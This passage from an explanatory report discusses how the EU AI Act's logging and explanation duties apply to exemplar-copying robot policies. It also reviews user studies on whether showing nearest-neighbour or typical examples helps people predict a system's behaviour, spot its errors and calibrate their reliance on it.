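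Systems already on the market when the duties begin are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. For instance-based policies, it is unclear what counts as a significant design change, because adding an exemplar can change what the robot does without changing any code. A single new demonstration is unlikely to qualify, but replacing half the store might. Saved versions of the store would at least show what changed and when.

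*Article 19*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires providers to keep the logs for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. This minimum applies to the logs, but reproducing a decision also requires the store and encoder the system used at the time.

### Who can ask for an explanation

The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out a right to an explanation for people affected by a decision that an organisation based on a high-risk system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure, and applies only where other EU law doesn't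 already provide it.

The amendment did not change when this article applies, which is still 2 August 2026, the general date in the original timetable that Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces. But the rules that define high-risk uses under Annex III apply only from December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on the right before then.

Article 86 would probably not help a worker hit by a warehouse robot, because the robot's swerve was not a decision the employer took about the worker on the basis of an output. It might help an applicant refused a loan. Suppose a bank classifies applicants by a vote among the five most similar earlier customers, and four of them failed to repay. A list of those customers shows what the vote was based on, but the bank can't simply disclose their finances. The list also doesn't show whether income, age or address made them similar to the applicant.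 Telling the applicant "You would have been accepted with €400 more income a month" gives them something to check and dispute. BEUC (2026), a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* that explanations must allow people to challenge decisions effectively, and a bare list of neighbours would seldom do that.

The bank also has to explain what part the system played. If an employee approved every refusal without reading it, the nearest neighbours effectively decided the outcome. If the employee investigated each case, the neighbours may have mattered little. The exemplar list would be the same in both cases. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) similarly argues that logging inputs, outputs and model versions is not enough where people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles and poor oversight.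 That is the paper's interpretation of the law, not a ruling, but Article 86 requires the bank to explain the system's role whether or not the interpretation is correct.

| Duty | How a list of exemplars helps | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risky situations | Large distances and conflicting actions can point to them | Accidents, near misses and human interventions |
| Identify substantial modifications | Hardly at all | Versions of the store, encoder and settings |
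| Monitor the system after sale | Shows which exemplars recur in failures | Outcomes of both successful and failed actions |
| Log biometric identification | Records what the search matched | Times of use, the database, the input and the people who checked |
| Explain the main elements of a decision | Shows the precedents behind the output | The features that mattered, in terms the person can dispute |
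| Explain the system's role | Not at all | What people did with the output |

Neither article requires a policy to have exemplars. A company that uses a neural network can log observations, versions, actions and interventions, and may meet Article 12 just as well as one whose robot copies recordings.

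## What people learn from being shown the exemplars

Suppose a screen shows a warehouse supervisor the exemplar that a robot is about to copy, next to the robot's current camera image. Even if the trace is complete and correct, the supervisor may be no better at knowing when to press the stop button, so researchers have to test people to find out whether exemplars help.

### Prediction, error detection and reliance

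Such tests can measure different abilities:

- **Prediction:** the person sees a situation and says what the policy will do.
- **Error detection:** the person sees what the policy did, or is about to do, and says whether it is right.
- **Reliance:** the person decides whether to let the policy act or to take over, and the researchers score the outcome.

A supervisor may correctly predict that the robot will turn left without realising that left is wrong. Averages can also be misleading, as in this invented case where the robot is right 90 times out of 100:

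| | Right actions accepted (of 90) | Wrong actions rejected (of 10) | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without exemplars | 72 | 6 | 78 |
| With exemplars | 86 | 3 | 89 |

The supervisor's score rises by 11 points, but the supervisor catches half as many errors. Exemplars could easily have this effect because a similar-looking recording makes almost any action seem to have a good precedent. Researchers therefore need to report results separately for right and wrong actions.

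Being satisfied with an explanation is different from having any of these abilities. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) reports that people in an online study generally rated every type of information about a robot as useful for deciding whether to use it. Those ratings don't show that the information would have improved their decisions. People may even prefer explanations that teach them less. In pilot tests for *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025), participants often gave higher ratings to exercises that confirmed what they already believed. *ReShap* (2026) describes a cleaner approach, in which researchers had 50 people work out what a decision tree would do in the game Ms. Pac-Man and recorded their accuracy separately from their trust in the tree.

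### Learning a robot's behaviour from examples

There seems to be no published study of people reading the traces of a copying policy. In the closest robot studies, people see examples of a policy's behaviour and are tested on what they learn.

In the main study, Narayan taught 39 people how two simulated robots moved around small grids. One robot delivered packages and lost points for crossing mud, and the other could save energy by riding a skateboard. One group watched demonstrations, predicted the robot's path in new grids and saw the correct path when they were wrong. A second group also explained their predictions, and a third had to correct a wrong path and explain the mistake. Neither addition had a significant effect on test scores immediately or a day later, when 30 people returned. With only 12 to 14 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. All three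 groups watched the demonstrations, so the results don't show how much the demonstrations helped.

Of the 25 people who gave written explanations, 15 reasoned mainly about costs and rewards, such as whether avoiding mud was worth a detour, and only two referred mainly to what they had seen the robot do. Those who reasoned about costs generally predicted better than the rest, because the robots did choose paths by weighing costs.

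The same habit could mislead people about a copying policy, which repeats recorded actions without weighing their pros and cons. If an expert once drove around a puddle, a supervisor may conclude that the robot avoids puddles. But the robot may repeat the detour after the puddle has dried, or drive through a new puddle because the nearest recording shows someone crossing a dry floor.

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether people could predict when a policy would fail. The policy drove a simulated racing car by comparing each scene with a few prototypes. One group of 25 people saw the prototypes, while another 25 read that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. Everyone rated how safely the car would drive in 20 scenes. The car drove safely in the ten scenes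 from the ordinary track and failed in the ten with new road types and red obstacles.

The two groups gave similar ratings to the safe scenes. In the scenes where the car failed, the group without prototypes tended to overestimate its safety, and the group with prototypes rated it more accurately. Vamshi and Yang present this without test statistics. The car also failed in every unfamiliar scene, so people could do well by distrusting any scene that looked unlike the prototypes. That is a sensible rule, but the study doesn't show whether they would also have distrusted unfamiliar scenes that the car could handle. The mention of millions of simulations may also have made the group without prototypes overconfident.

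The result agrees with an earlier one in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023), which reported that such policies led to better-calibrated trust and better task performance than standard explanations or an unexplained policy.

These findings may not apply to a trace that shows the nearest exemplar. The racing car's prototypes stay the same in every scene, so it is easy to see that none of them contains a red obstacle. A nearest-neighbour search instead picks the best match for each scene, which can make an unfamiliar scene look more familiar than it is.

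### Nearest neighbours and wrong answers

Most evidence about nearest neighbours comes from image classifiers. In *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label sports photos as baseball. After the first 20 photos, one group also saw the four images closest to each photo on a map of the classifier's features. In the last block of 20 photos, this group predicted 14.3 labels correctly on average, and the control group predicted 12.8.

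However, the classifier was right on 14 of the 20 photos in each block, so someone who always expected it to give the correct label would have scored about 14. Seeing the neighbours therefore raised people's scores from below that level to barely above it. People did better when more of the neighbours had the label the classifier would give.

Seeing the neighbours also made people less accurate at classifying the photos themselves. The group correctly identified 98.9% of photos as baseball or not before the neighbours appeared, but only 92% to 93% afterwards. The control group stayed at about 98%. The researchers had chosen photos whose neighbours often belonged to the other class, so the effect may usually be smaller. It is still worrying for supervision, because a supervisor has to judge the scene independently to catch the robot's mistakes.

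Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people to judge whether a classifier had labelled photos correctly. Before each judgement, everyone saw three clear training images of the predicted class, then the photo with its label and the classifier's confidence. One group also saw the three training images of that class nearest to the photo.

| Material | Confidence only | Confidence and nearest images |
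|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects and animals | 72.4% | 76.1% |
| Dog breeds | 61.7% | 57.2% |

The loss on dog breeds was statistically significant. For everyday images, Nguyen and colleagues report a significant advantage over two kinds of heatmap, but not over confidence alone. The classifier had mislabelled two-thirds of the test images, half of those because the researchers had altered them to fool it. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have scored about 67%, better than either group did on dogs.

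These averages combine right and wrong labels, so they don't prove that the neighbours persuaded people to accept errors, though that is a plausible explanation. When the classifier picks the wrong breed, the search returns the dogs of that breed that look most like the one in the photo, and few people know the breeds well enough to notice the differences.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) measured separately how often people believed correct and wrong predictions. They ran 19 studies of 50 people each, including tests of ProtoPNet, a bird classifier that matches parts of a photo to patches of training images. When people saw a prediction with its matched patches, they believed 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones. If half of all predictions were wrong, only 58% of the predictions people believed would be right.

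Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but their evidence for ProtoPNet is weaker than that term suggests. With 50 people whose results varied widely, 53.6% is not clearly different from the 50% expected from guessing. The study also had no group that judged the predictions without patches, so the patches may not have caused the false beliefs. The evidence is stronger for one of the heatmap methods, where people believed 67.2% of the wrong predictions.

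In another test, people chose among four predictions, each with its own patches. They picked the correct one 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, but this test included only photos that ProtoPNet had classified correctly.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that Kim and colleagues hid the similarity scores that ProtoPNet uses and split its prototypes by class. The criticism is fair, and a robot's trace would normally include distances. But scores may not help much if the model's measure of similarity doesn't match people's, and Kim and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's similarity ratings and ProtoPNet's scores.

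Participants still liked having explanations. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate before they would choose it, with the largest margin for high-risk uses. After they learned their task scores, their average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5.

### Nearest or typical examples

The nearest exemplar may not be the best one for exposing a mistake. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested this on 98 English speakers, using handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Half of the classifier's 36 answers were wrong. One group saw the three nearest training images of the predicted digit, and the other saw three images more typical of it. Participants rated their agreement with each answer from 1 to 5.

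| | Nearest images | Typical images |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with right answers | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Agreement with wrong answers | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Correct judgements | 65% | 70% |
| Time per image | 15.7 s | 12.9 s |

Seeing typical images rather than the nearest ones made people more sceptical of wrong answers without affecting their view of right ones. If a badly written 4 gets the label 7, the mistake is easier to see beside clear 7s than beside the nearest 7s, which may be badly written too. Nobody judged the digits without examples, so the nearest images could still have been better than none. The groups did not differ significantly in trust, satisfaction or how helpful they found the images, so a satisfaction survey alone would have missed the improvement.

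A copying policy's trace still has to include the nearest exemplar, but a designer could show typical exemplars of the same action beside it, labelled as ones the robot did not copy.

### How far the results apply to robots

A copying policy's exemplar is the real source of its output, unlike the images in most of these studies. The supervisor sees the same thing either way, so there is probably still a risk that a similar picture will persuade someone to accept an error. The percentages from these studies do not transfer to copying policies, because they depend on the images, the share of errors and how much people already know.

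People can usually tell whether a robot is reaching for the right cup, a task that resembles judging everyday objects. It is harder to tell whether a gripper is closing half a second too early, and a supervisor trying to do so may be more like the people who judged dog breeds. Ford and Keane's participants also took 13 to 16 seconds per image, which is far too long for checking each action of a robot that acts ten times a second. The results are more relevant to reviewing a failure afterwards, or to approving one long movement before it starts, as with MT3's overlaid scans.

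Researchers also need a different test of prediction, because anyone who sees the exemplar that a copying policy has retrieved can read off the next action without understanding the policy. They would have to show people some past traces and then ask what the robot will do in a new situation, before revealing the retrieved exemplar.

### Choosing what to put on the screen

The studies of nearest neighbours showed people three or four images and did not compare different numbers of images. Showing several exemplars can reveal disagreement among their actions that a single exemplar would hide. But if they all show the same action, they may only make a wrong action look better supported.

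Showing the nearest exemplar with a different action could counter this. Ford and Keane cite earlier research that found examples near a class boundary are often more informative than the nearest ones. In their own study and that of Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, every neighbour came from the predicted class, so the neighbours gave people no reason to consider another answer. For the two-exemplar robot, the screen would show both turns, and the supervisor could compare them with the floor ahead. The second exemplar is a real recording, unlike a computed counterfactual. Narayan's wrong paths had no clear effect, but that is only weak evidence against this idea, because they offered a different kind of contrast by showing what the robot would not do in the same situation.

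Marking which parts of the images matched may also help. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) introduces classifiers that match regions of a photo to regions of stored examples and show people the matches. In a large study with everyday images and photos of birds, people rejected wrong answers more accurately with these matches than with any other explanation tested, including plain nearest neighbours. The classifiers were one to two percentage points less accurate than standard ones on ordinary images. For a robot, the marks would have to come from the comparison the policy actually makes.

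Explanations can use words instead of exemplars. MIT News reported in September 2026 that a system called CW-Net, which explains a self-driving car's decisions through named concepts, helped safety drivers on a private track predict the car's behaviour more accurately.

None of these studies compares still images with video clips. A still shows the moment that the search matched, but two recordings can start from nearly the same picture and continue differently. A clip is therefore better at showing what the robot will do when its policy copies a long run of actions. But a clip of a successful demonstration ends with the cup on the shelf, which could make a supervisor too confident that the robot will succeed. A designer could reduce this risk by stopping the clip before the outcome is visible.
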